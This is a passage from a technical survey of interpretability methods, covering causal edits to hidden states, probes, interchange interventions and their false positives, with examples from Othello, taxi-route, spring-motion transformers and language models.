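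These edits do not show how the network computes the board. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to update the board after each move, and this network has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. Other researchers later examined its individual units and argued that it fills in the board using many local rules. For example, one rule might mark a few squares as the opponent's whenever a player moves at the end of a row and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Such a rule is sometimes wrong, and other rules then correct it.

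This "bag of rules" account is compatible with the edits, because it describes how the network arrives at the board, while the edits test whether later layers use the board. But the account suggests that the network could get unusual boards wrong.

The network may also be able to find legal moves without using the full board. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Editing the board in these positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network uses the board there too, perhaps alongside a shortcut. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also found the board's layout in seven language models trained on Othello moves.

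### Networks that play two versions of Othello

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost trapped discs. In another, a move removes trapped discs, and players may move next to any of their own discs. They trained separate probes for each game, then used the probe directions from one game to edit the networks' representation of the board in the other. These edits worked nearly as well as those made with the matching probe, so the networks appear to represent the board in largely the same way for both games.

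The directions for the two games were almost the same in the first mixture (cosine about 0.95) but less similar in the second (about 0.67). An edit can therefore succeed with a direction quite different from the one fitted to the game, at least if the edit is strong. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once but caution that this may be more than is needed.

They also edited another intermediate quantity, the probability that the moves so far come from ordinary Othello rather than the flipping variant. Many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Linear probes estimated this probability with about 90% accuracy in layers 5 to 8. Adding the direction for the variant at layer 5 shifted the network's predictions towards the variant's moves, but adding it at layers 6 to 8 had little effect. A quantity can therefore remain readable at layers where editing it no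 longer changes the output much, perhaps because the network has already used it.

The layer at which the edit works also depends on the games. In the mixture with the variant that removes discs, the edit worked at layers 2 and 3 but had almost no effect at layer 5. A researcher who tried only layer 5 would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't use the quantity.

For the flipping variant, Chawla and colleagues traced the choice of game to a few components in layers 4 and 5. They tested edits to these components on openings that fit both games, looking only at moves legal in exactly one of them. Without an edit, 48% of the probability on such moves went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Editing the components raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction. As a control, they edited another attention head in layer 5 (one of the units that make up the attention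 part) along a direction fitted to that head, and the share did not change. This control is stricter than editing along a random direction because the direction was fitted by the same procedure.

How important a component appears also depends on which output is measured. Disabling these components lowered the total probability on legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but it raised the probability on moves that are legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115, more than a hundredfold. An average over all moves would have made the components look unimportant.

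### A street map in a network trained on taxi rides

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, and the network had to predict the next turn. The best network chose legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan. Forcing the taxi to make detours also made the network much less reliable. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true map.

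In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the same network's hidden states from rides at each of 4,516 intersections, then subtracted the overall average to get a direction for each intersection. Matching a hidden state at layer 18 to the nearest of these averages identified the taxi's current intersection 99.7% of the time.

To find out whether the network uses this position, they chose two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the destination but require different moves to reach it. They let the taxi drive to X and then made a single edit at layer 11:

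h → h + 1.5u(T) − 1.5u(X)

The list of turns still leads to X, but the edited hidden state encodes the taxi's location as T. With this edit, the network chose the move that leads from T to the destination in 93.0% of 200 scenes. It never chose that move without an edit, and chose it in 8.0% of scenes when the edit used random intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues chose the strength of 1.5 by comparing results on these same 200 scenes, so the 93.0% may be slightly too high. They then tested all 24,877 suitable scenes. The average probability of the correct move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%, and the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of the intersections. Directions taken from a linear probe succeeded at most 59.0% of the time, although the probe was up to 98.1% accurate, so a direction can read a quantity well but be much less effective at changing it.

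To test whether the network also represented how streets connect intersections, they inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's direction increased most. The correct next intersection had the largest increase for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

The taxi experiment is a good example of checking for unrelated damage. Two dimensions of the hidden state encode the direction of the destination. After they were removed, the taxi reached 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%, while at least 99.5% of its moves remained legal. Removing two random dimensions left the share of destinations reached at 94%. The edit therefore impaired route-finding but not the network's ability to follow the streets.

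Beckmann and colleagues found that a network with a good internal map can still yield a bad reconstructed map because it sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the rides used to reconstruct the map. In these states, the encoded position is weaker, and the directions that encode other intersections interfere with it. When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

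The incoherent map was therefore poor evidence that the network had not learned the streets. Vafa and colleagues were still right that the network's routes are unreliable. With forced detours, strengthening the decoded position raised the success rate only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

### Counting characters in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues edited the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was a text with lines of at most 50 characters, whose last line breaks off after "element with atomic number 13, also called", at 42 characters. A space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model predicts a line break. In a matching prompt about element 50, "tin" brings the line to only 46 characters, and the model writes the word.

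To change the count from 42 to another value c, they used averages:

h → h − μ(42) + μ(c)

where μ(c) is the average hidden state at points where the line has c characters. They made this change at three early layers and at the last two words, keeping the two counts six characters apart so that they agreed with each other. Changing only six dimensions of the hidden state was enough to change whether the model broke the line. When they removed these dimensions altogether, the model's predictions became much worse only where a line break should come next. Removing the same number of random dimensions served as the control.

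The edit might also affect the output by changing an observable quantity that correlates with the character count. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model's first layer estimates the character count from the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) since the last line break, at about four characters each, then corrects for long and short tokens. Lines with 42 characters have more tokens on average than lines with 30, so replacing one group's average with the other's changes both the character count and the token count. Averaging only over lines with the same number of tokens would help separate the two.

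As further evidence, the researchers traced how attention heads compare the character count with the line width, and used this to find inputs that would confuse the model. In lists of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark a new place to start counting. Inserting them into the aluminum prompt disrupted the model's prediction of a line break even though the line length stayed the same. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect, and the few that caused substantial disruption were mostly related to code.

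Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the model using only probes and edits, and made little progress. They had not thought to distinguish the character count from the line width, and did not expect the model to encode the width only at line breaks. A failed edit may therefore mean that the researchers have chosen the wrong quantity or are looking for it in the wrong place.

### Features that a probe reads but the output ignores

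A probe combines many features of the hidden state, and the output may depend on only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a linear probe for truth in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its hidden states into 16,384 features.

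They ranked the features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights, and separately by how much a small change in the feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. They then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed.

| Features removed | Main test | Average of five repeats | Separate test statements |
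|---|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13.0% to 26.9% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High on the probe's list only | 6.1% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The first row gives a range because the number of features removed varied from 16 to 54. The model always gave a valid answer, so the edits had not simply broken it. Removing the features found only on the probe's list shifted the probe's reading more than removing the shared features did (a relative shift of 0.24, against 0.05). A shift in the probe's reading is therefore not enough to show that an edit changed something the model uses.

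The shared features were expected to have the largest effect, since Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The weak effect of the other probe features is more informative, although the gap between the two groups was smaller on the separate test statements. A large probe weight also matters little if the feature is usually inactive. When the researchers accounted for activity in choosing probe features, removing 16 of them changed 17.6% of the answers.

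The edits did not make the model more truthful. In a test of 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of a signal for truth. But the same pattern would appear if the edited features only made the word "True" more likely. Using other answer words, such as "A" and "B" with meanings that vary between prompts, would help distinguish the two explanations.

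### How a working edit can mislead

An edit to w can succeed in a network that never computes w if the probe reads an observable correlated with it. When x₁ stays close to 2, for example, a linear probe can read w as y₁/2. Raising the probe's reading from 3 to 4 then raises the stored y₁ from 6 to 8. The network that divides x₂ by x₁ multiplies that ratio, here 2.5, by 8 and gets 20, which is the correct answer for w = 4.

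The usual controls would not detect this false positive. An edit along a random direction would probably have little effect, and changing w to 2 would give 2.5 × 4 = 10, which is also the right answer. The researcher has to try the same edit on problems where the observable has a different relationship to the quantity. With x₁ = 4, y₁ = 12 and x₂ = 5, the multiplier is still 3, but adding 2 to y₁ now gives 14 × 5/4 = 17.5 instead of 20. This reveals the false positive, provided that the network still works when x₁ is 4.

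An edit can also affect other features directly, because networks often pack more features into a hidden state than it has dimensions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) analyse this problem in *Superposition Without Interference?*. If two features have directions of length 1, adding δ of one changes the reading of the other by δ times the cosine between them. In the taxi network, the average cosine between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 0.67, so moving the taxi to one intersection also adds, on average, about two thirds as much of that neighbour. The two have the same legal moves in 61% of cases, so a test that checked only whether the next move was legal would often miss the error.

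Miller and colleagues reduced the overlap by retraining a small language model around features with nearly perpendicular directions. In an arithmetic problem about Mike, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer, 624. The edit was precise, but they had altered the model to make such edits easier.

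Strong edits can push the hidden state outside its normal range. In the taxi network, the success rate rose from 76.5% at a strength of 1 to 93.0% at 1.5, but fell to 83.0% at 3. Even a moderate edit can create a combination that no input produces, such as a hidden state with x₁ = 2, y₁ = 6 and w = 4. If the output then changes exactly as predicted, as it did on the impossible Othello boards, the evidence is strong. If it doesn't, the network may still use the quantity on ordinary inputs but fail on such an unusual hidden state. Copying a value from a run on another input, called an interchange intervention, at least ensures that the value itself is realistic.

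An edit can also fail because the network has another copy of the quantity. When Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer of the Othello network, the next layer could change it back, so they edited several layers in a row. The taxi network computes its position partly from those it encoded at earlier moves. When Beckmann and colleagues deleted all of those earlier positions, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of 27 to 34 moves. When they kept only the latest six, it was still 91.7%. Somebody who deleted only the older positions could wrongly conclude that the network hardly uses past positions.

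In the y = wx example, a network that averages two copies of w would output 17.5 if a researcher changed only one of them from 3 to 4. Changing both would give 20. But the researcher would have to find every copy, and the larger edit is more likely to disturb something else.

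## Swapping activations to test a causal model

A researcher can test a hypothesis about how a network gets from input to output by expressing the hypothesis as a simple program, making the same swaps in the network and the program, and comparing the results over many swaps. Each swap, called an interchange intervention, replaces a value in one run with the corresponding value from a run on another input.

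### A swap in a network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it first forms S = a + b. The researcher writes this as a causal model, a list of variables with a rule for calculating each one:

S = a + b

output = S + c

On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 1 + 2 = 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 4 + 5 = 9 and the output is 15. If a researcher moves S from the second run into the first and leaves c at 3, the causal model gives 9 + 3 = 12.

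She then does the same in the network. She runs it on both inputs, (1, 2, 3), called the base, and (4, 5, 6), called the source. She copies the part of the hidden state that she thinks holds S from the source run into the base run, then runs the later layers. If she is right, the output will be 12. That is the wrong answer to both problems, so the network cannot reach it by solving either one.

A single swap is weak evidence because different quantities can predict the same output. If the copied part held b + c instead of S, the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. A source of (4, 5, 10) distinguishes the two, because copying S still gives 12 while copying b + c gives 16. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network produces the output the causal model predicts.

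This score needs a baseline because a swap that does nothing can still count as a success. If a, b and c are random digits, this happens in the 6.7% of pairs where the base and the source have the same S. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing scores 50%.

Causal abstraction is the claim that a network implements a simpler causal model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it with a function τ that translates states of the network into values of the model's variables. For every input and every intervention, it must be true that

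τ(state of the network after the intervention) = state of the causal model after the matching intervention

Trained networks rarely meet this standard exactly, and interchange intervention accuracy measures how close they come. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. Researchers also need an alignment, which assigns each variable a separate part of the network and may leave other parts unassigned.

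### Learning which directions carry the variable

Early studies looked for each variable in a group of individual neurons, meaning entries of the hidden state. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail with a tiny network that decides whether two statements p and q are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its hidden state is

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Moving p from the source should make both statements true. But copying h₁, which is 0.60 in the source, gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false".

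The hidden state is the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates it back, swaps p and then reapplies the rotation, the sum becomes 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08 and the network outputs "true". All the other swaps work too. The first attempt failed only because no single neuron represents p.

Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation. Let R be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swapped hidden state is

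h′ = h(base) + Rᵀ(R h(source) − R h(base))

The swap replaces the hidden state's values along those k directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. The network's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts R until the network's outputs after swaps match the causal model's. Unlike a probe, which is trained on the variable's values, R is trained on the network's behavior after a swap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the method to study how Llama does addition.

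Geiger and colleagues tested it on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the two pairs are both equal or both unequal. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a three-layer network to perfect accuracy, then tried three hypotheses about its intermediate variables. These are the accuracies for a network with 16 neurons per layer, using eight directions:

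| Variables in the causal model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the left pair is equal | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three causal models solve the task, but only the one that compares both pairs fits the first layer perfectly. The best group of neurons from an exhaustive search reached 0.60 for that model, and the neurons closest to the learned directions reached 0.73. The scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three attempts and come from the pairs used to train R, but this effect is too small to explain the gap between 1.00 and 0.52.

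### When the swapped part holds only the inputs

A network that adds three inputs a, b and c can pass every swap test for the intermediate sum S = a + b without computing S. Suppose its hidden state contains separate copies of a and b, and a later layer adds all three numbers at once. Moving both copies from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, the same output we would predict if the network computed S.

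To detect this, researchers can try to split the part they have found. If it contains separate copies, some smaller part will hold *a* alone, and moving that will give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which no smaller part will do if it contains only the sum. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the first to look for such a split. In the hierarchical equality network, the second rotation could move the first object's identity with an accuracy of only 0.51. The network had kept whether the two objects were equal but not their identities, at least in any form that could be isolated by a rotation.

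A version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another gave the opposite result. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Swapping the supposed relation between the words (a taxi is a kind of car) succeeded every time in layer 9, but the second rotation separated out the identity of one word with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The apparent relation was just the two words stored side by side, and the network can read both directly from its input. A perfect swap score shows that the output depends on the swapped part, but the further test is needed to show that the network had computed anything by that point.

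### An alignment map for any algorithm

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, the function that says which part of the hidden state stands for which variable. The definition of causal abstraction would allow any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom the claim becomes empty. For any network and any algorithm that gives the right answers, some alignment map makes every swap succeed. They assume that

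- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can
- different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer
- in every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it
- the network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and a spare one in each layer
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption is realistic for transformers, as the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues shows. The third assumption can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though this seems to be uncommon.

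The addition network shows how the proof works. The alignment map gives each hidden state new coordinates, one of which stands for S. The map is chosen so that, for hidden states produced by actual inputs, each coordinate alone identifies the entire input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. The coordinate for S then determines S, because S is a + b and the input includes both a and b.

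After the swap, that coordinate identifies (4, 5, 6), while the other coordinates still identify (1, 2, 3). No real input produces this mixture, so the map can still send it to any unused hidden state. The causal model requires an output of 12, so we define the map to send the mixture to a state from which the later layers produce 12. The third assumption guarantees that at least one such state exists. Small changes to that state do not alter the answer, so infinitely many other states also work, enough for every mixture to have its own. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

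The map works as a lookup table that already contains the answers. It would equally support the odd hypothesis that the network first computes a + 2b, then subtracts b and adds c. Under that hypothesis, the same swap should give 14 − 2 + 3 = 15, and the map would send the mixture to a state that produces 15.

### Near-perfect scores on untrained networks

When Geiger and colleagues applied their method to networks with random weights, it did no better than chance on small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can apply nonlinear transformations to the hidden state as well as rotations. On the hierarchical equality task, this map was nearly perfect in all three layers for the hypothesis that the network compares the two items in each pair. The earlier finding that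 the results of these comparisons are in the first layer therefore depends on allowing only rotations. The most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With the flexible map, accuracy was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

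The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and a linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy at the task.

A flexible map does not always succeed in practice. Accuracy for the hypothesis that the hierarchical equality network stores the first object stayed near 50% even with the reversible network as the map. That map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but could not exceed 55% on 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a network of a given size can represent it or learn it from examples.

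### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear maps. The theorem does not apply to these, because a linear map cannot send each mixture to an arbitrary point. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. But the restriction makes an assumption about how the network stores its variables, which is part of what researchers want to discover. Even a linear map may also supply some of the solution, since Sutter and colleagues found that such a map's accuracy sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy at the task.

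Another option is to report the accuracy of maps of increasing complexity, treating the map like a probe, since both can learn a task by themselves. The Pythia results suggest that this comparison is informative, because the trained model needed a much simpler map than the untrained one. However, Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity, and the debate about probes never settled that question.

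The most convincing reply is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. In the first Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked on the random network. On the trained network, the flexible map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. A map that acts as a lookup table should fail on new names because it has no entries for them, but a variable that the network itself computes should be present for any name. This result comes from one task and one size of model.

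*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* criticises the habit of reporting interchange intervention accuracy as a single number, without its uncertainty. With 400 test swaps and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 93%, and retraining the map from another starting point adds further variation. Sutter and colleagues repeated their Pythia experiment on five separately trained copies of the 410-million-weight model and found no good map for one of them. *Dead Salmons* also notes that a high score for one hypothesis does not rule out an equally high score for an incompatible one.

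### Subspace illusions

Linear maps can also produce false positives. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Neel Nanda and others described an "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Swapping activations along a direction can activate a parallel pathway that changes the output as predicted, even though the network does not use that direction on ordinary inputs.

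Suppose the addition network's hidden state has four entries, r, p, q and c, and the later layers output

r + 2q + c

On every ordinary input, r and p both equal a + b, and q is zero. The network uses r and ignores p. Swapping along the direction halfway between p and q, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, raises p from 3 to 6 and q from 0 to 3, so the output is 3 + 6 + 3 = 12. The swap also works for every other pair of inputs, so the accuracy is 100%, even though the direction combines an entry that later layers ignore with one that is zero on every ordinary input.

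Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, the reply argued that these illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that whether they count as errors depends on the definition of causality. Wu and colleagues also argued that a swap isn't inherently wrong because it changes parts of the hidden state that later layers don't use. A simple example supports this. If two entries both equal S and later layers use only one, changing both from 3 to 9 is still a valid swap of S, even though changing the unused entry has no effect.

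The first example is misleading because the entry q never varies on ordinary inputs. Researchers can check for this by measuring how much the hidden state normally varies along each part of the direction. They can also swap a larger part of the hidden state, which should carry S if the smaller part inside it does. Replacing both p and q with their source values gives p = 9 and q = 0, and the output goes back to 6.

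*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related false positive in which both directions vary on ordinary inputs. In its example, a language model correctly writes "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing later leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But a map can use a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that makes a verb singular or plural. Swapping activations along that halfway direction from the sentence about the woman into the one about the man pushes the model towards "are", as if gender controlled the form of the verb.

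They call this a parasite feature, because it uses one direction to tell inputs apart and an unrelated one to steer the output. Real models have no such added neuron, but many of their directions separate inputs by features the model does not use for the task. Distributed alignment search found parasite features in existing models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition when it used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

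The model's unedited outputs are enough to disprove the hypothesis in the gender example, since it predicts "are" after "the woman" and the model writes "is". But researchers looking for an intermediate quantity usually have to test hypotheses that correctly predict the model's output on every ordinary input, so unedited outputs can't show which of them are false.

### Swaps that produce unnatural hidden states

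Like other edits, a swap can create a combination of values that no input produces. For example, if an addition network stores a and b as well as their sum S, a swap could leave it with a = 1, b = 2 and S = 9.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that it is hard to keep swapped hidden states within the range the network ordinarily produces. Suppose the ordinary hidden states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates will eventually leave any region except a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods on real networks: adding a difference of averages, rewriting the hidden state with a sparse autoencoder,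 and distributed alignment search. All three moved the hidden states further from the ordinary ones than chance variation would.

An unnatural state created by a swap is often harmless. For example, if the later layers use only the sign of a variable, an unusually large positive value has the same effect as an ordinary positive one. The danger is that an unnatural state may activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

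In one constructed example, three neurons in a small network feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Ordinary inputs from class A activate the first or the second neuron, and no ordinary input activates the third. A researcher takes a hidden state from class B and adds the average difference between the classes. The score rises to 0.5 and the network answers A, as the researcher hoped. But only the third neuron is active, so the experiment doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, so a researcher who tested only the first kind of context would miss the second effect.

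One remedy is to train the alignment map to produce more natural states. In the addition example, the state after the swap should have S = 9 and c = 3, so the training target is the average hidden state over real inputs with those values, such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3). On artificial data with ten classes, training on this target instead of the network's outputs reduced the distance to ordinary states from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also worked better on classes left out of training. Across these experiments, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the omitted classes.

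Grant and colleagues added the target to the usual training objective of a language model with seven billion parameters. When they gave the target a small weight, the swapped states became more natural without reducing accuracy. They warn that this lowers the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it. It should help against the illusion involving q, which requires a value that never occurs naturally. It may help less with parasite features, because their directions already vary on ordinary inputs.

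### Comparing methods on a shared benchmark

Researchers used to evaluate each new method on their own tasks with their own measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Half of it compares methods for locating causal variables, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The language models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and every method must use the same pairs of base and source inputs. For the sentences about people, a private test set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data, so a map that has memorised names should fail.

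Looking for a task's variables inside a model is useful only if the model can do the task. Llama got 96% of the additions right and GPT-2 Small got none, so a high swap score for addition in GPT-2 Small would be suspect.

Distributed alignment search located variables best on the benchmark, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. The comparison somewhat favours distributed alignment search, because it trains on the outputs after swaps, which the benchmark also scores. A sparse autoencoder trains only to reconstruct hidden states. Even so, the result is evidence against treating sparse autoencoder features as ready-made causal variables.

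The RAVEL benchmark also penalises swaps that change too much. *HyperDAS* (2025) describes RAVEL's two scores as the share of swaps that change the intended attribute and the share that leave other attributes alone. For example, a swap meant to change a city's language should not change its continent. Copying the entire hidden state from the source would do very well on the first score and very badly on the second.

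*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods located variables substantially better in a later competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One possible explanation is that the models store some variables in forms that a rotation cannot isolate. Another, suggested by the any-algorithm theorem, is that the more flexible maps supplied part of the answers themselves. Training the same maps on randomly initialised copies of the models and testing the maps on unfamiliar names and numbers would show how much of the improvement comes from the maps.

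## Choosing between rival intermediates that give the same output

A probe can also be misled by an intermediate quantity from a different method that would give the same output. Kantamneni and colleagues studied this problem in small transformers that predict the motion of a mass on a spring, a task for which three textbook methods each use a different intermediate.

### Three ways to predict a spring

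A mass on a frictionless spring oscillates at a fixed frequency ω₀. Its position x changes at a rate equal to its velocity v, and v changes at the rate −ω₀²x. A 2 × 2 matrix, A, contains these two rules. The transformer receives a series of positions and velocities at equal intervals Δt and has to predict the next pair. Both ω₀ and Δt vary from series to series, and the transformer receives neither.

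- A linear multistep method adds up several recent states and their rates of change. Its intermediate is AΔt.
- A Taylor expansion starts from the latest state and adds smaller and smaller corrections, which use AΔt, (AΔt)², (AΔt)³ and so on. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for (AΔt)³, because AΔt would not distinguish this method from the first.
- The matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), converts the latest state into the next one exactly.

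With θ = ω₀Δt, the third method amounts to

next x = x cos θ + (v/ω₀) sin θ

next v = v cos θ − ω₀x sin θ

The first two methods are accurate only for short steps. With ω₀ = 1, x = 1 and v = 0, the true position after a time of 0.5 is 0.878, and a third-order Taylor expansion gives 0.875. After a time of 3, the true position is −0.99, but the expansion gives −3.5. The training data included steps as long as a full oscillation, so a network that relied on either approximation would make large errors.

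Any one of the three matrices is almost always enough to calculate the other two, so a sufficiently flexible probe would find all three in any network that contained one. The rival explanations differ on which matrix is easy to read from the hidden state and which one the later layers apply to the current position and velocity.

### Four criteria and two new probes

Kantamneni and colleagues developed their criteria on the y = wx task, with w between −0.75 and 0.75. They propose that if a network uses a method with a particular intermediate,

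1. a probe can decode the intermediate from the hidden states
2. networks that perform better encode it better
3. the intermediate explains almost all the variance of some hidden state
4. editing the intermediate changes the output as the method predicts.

They state the last two as "if and only if" conditions, so that meeting them would also prove that the network uses the method.

For the first criterion, they designed a polynomial probe, which they call a Taylor probe. A network might store w² instead of w. Since w is equally likely to be positive or negative, w² has no correlation with w, and an ordinary linear probe for w would score zero. The polynomial probe looks for whichever combination

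a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ

the hidden state predicts best. Powers above the second added nothing useful in these networks. The probe's success is a weaker result than decoding w itself, because a network that stores only w² has lost the sign.

The third criterion uses a reverse probe, which predicts the hidden state from the intermediate, much like the encoding probe of Shen and colleagues. A researcher can also use a reverse probe to edit the hidden state, by choosing a new value for the intermediate, calculating the hidden state the probe predicts for it, and putting that state into the network.

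In the y = wx networks, they used such edits to set w to 0.5, then divided the output by x to find the multiplier the network had applied. The edit fully succeeded in 4 of the 25 networks, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16. In networks that stored w², the multipliers clustered around both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the stored value doesn't include the sign of w.

### What the spring networks contained

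For the spring, they trained another 25 transformers, with one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers. The first and third rows of the table give the best result among the networks.

| Measure | AΔt | (AΔt)³ | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of a linear probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Share of hidden-state variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
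| Networks in which the edit beat guessing | 44% | 44% | 72% |

For the last row, they replaced a hidden state with the reverse probe's prediction from the true intermediate. The edit counted as beating guessing if the network's error stayed below that of always predicting the average. This test is easy to pass, but the errors with the matrix exponential were also about ten times smaller than with its rivals.

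They then changed Δt in the calculation of the intermediate, to see whether the network would predict the motion for the new interval. They tried this on two networks, one of which had the best reverse-probe scores for AΔt and (AΔt)³. The matrix exponential gave the most accurate edits even in that network.

The matrix exponential has a small advantage in these comparisons because its reverse probe has an extra input for fitting the hidden state. For a frictionless spring, it contains three different varying numbers, while each rival contains two. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes controls that would help here. It tests whether language models represent numbers along a helix by inserting points from a fitted helix into the hidden states. The helix did better than a baseline made from the directions in which the hidden states vary most. When the researchers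 shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix no longer had the right effect, so its flexibility alone could not explain the result.

### Hidden states built from one candidate

All three intermediates pass the first criterion to some extent. To find out whether the networks needed all three, Kantamneni and colleagues made synthetic hidden states from the matrix exponential alone and repeated the analysis. The probe scores and explained variance for AΔt and (AΔt)³ were close to those from the real networks. The evidence for these two rivals may therefore be a by-product of the matrix exponential.

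A linear probe can score well on AΔt or (AΔt)³ even if the hidden state stores neither. If every spring had the same frequency, θ would be spread evenly between 0 and 2π. A linear probe that could read only sin θ and cos θ would then predict AΔt with an R² of 0.61 and (AΔt)³ with an R² of 0.60. The figures are different for the real data, which contain many frequencies.

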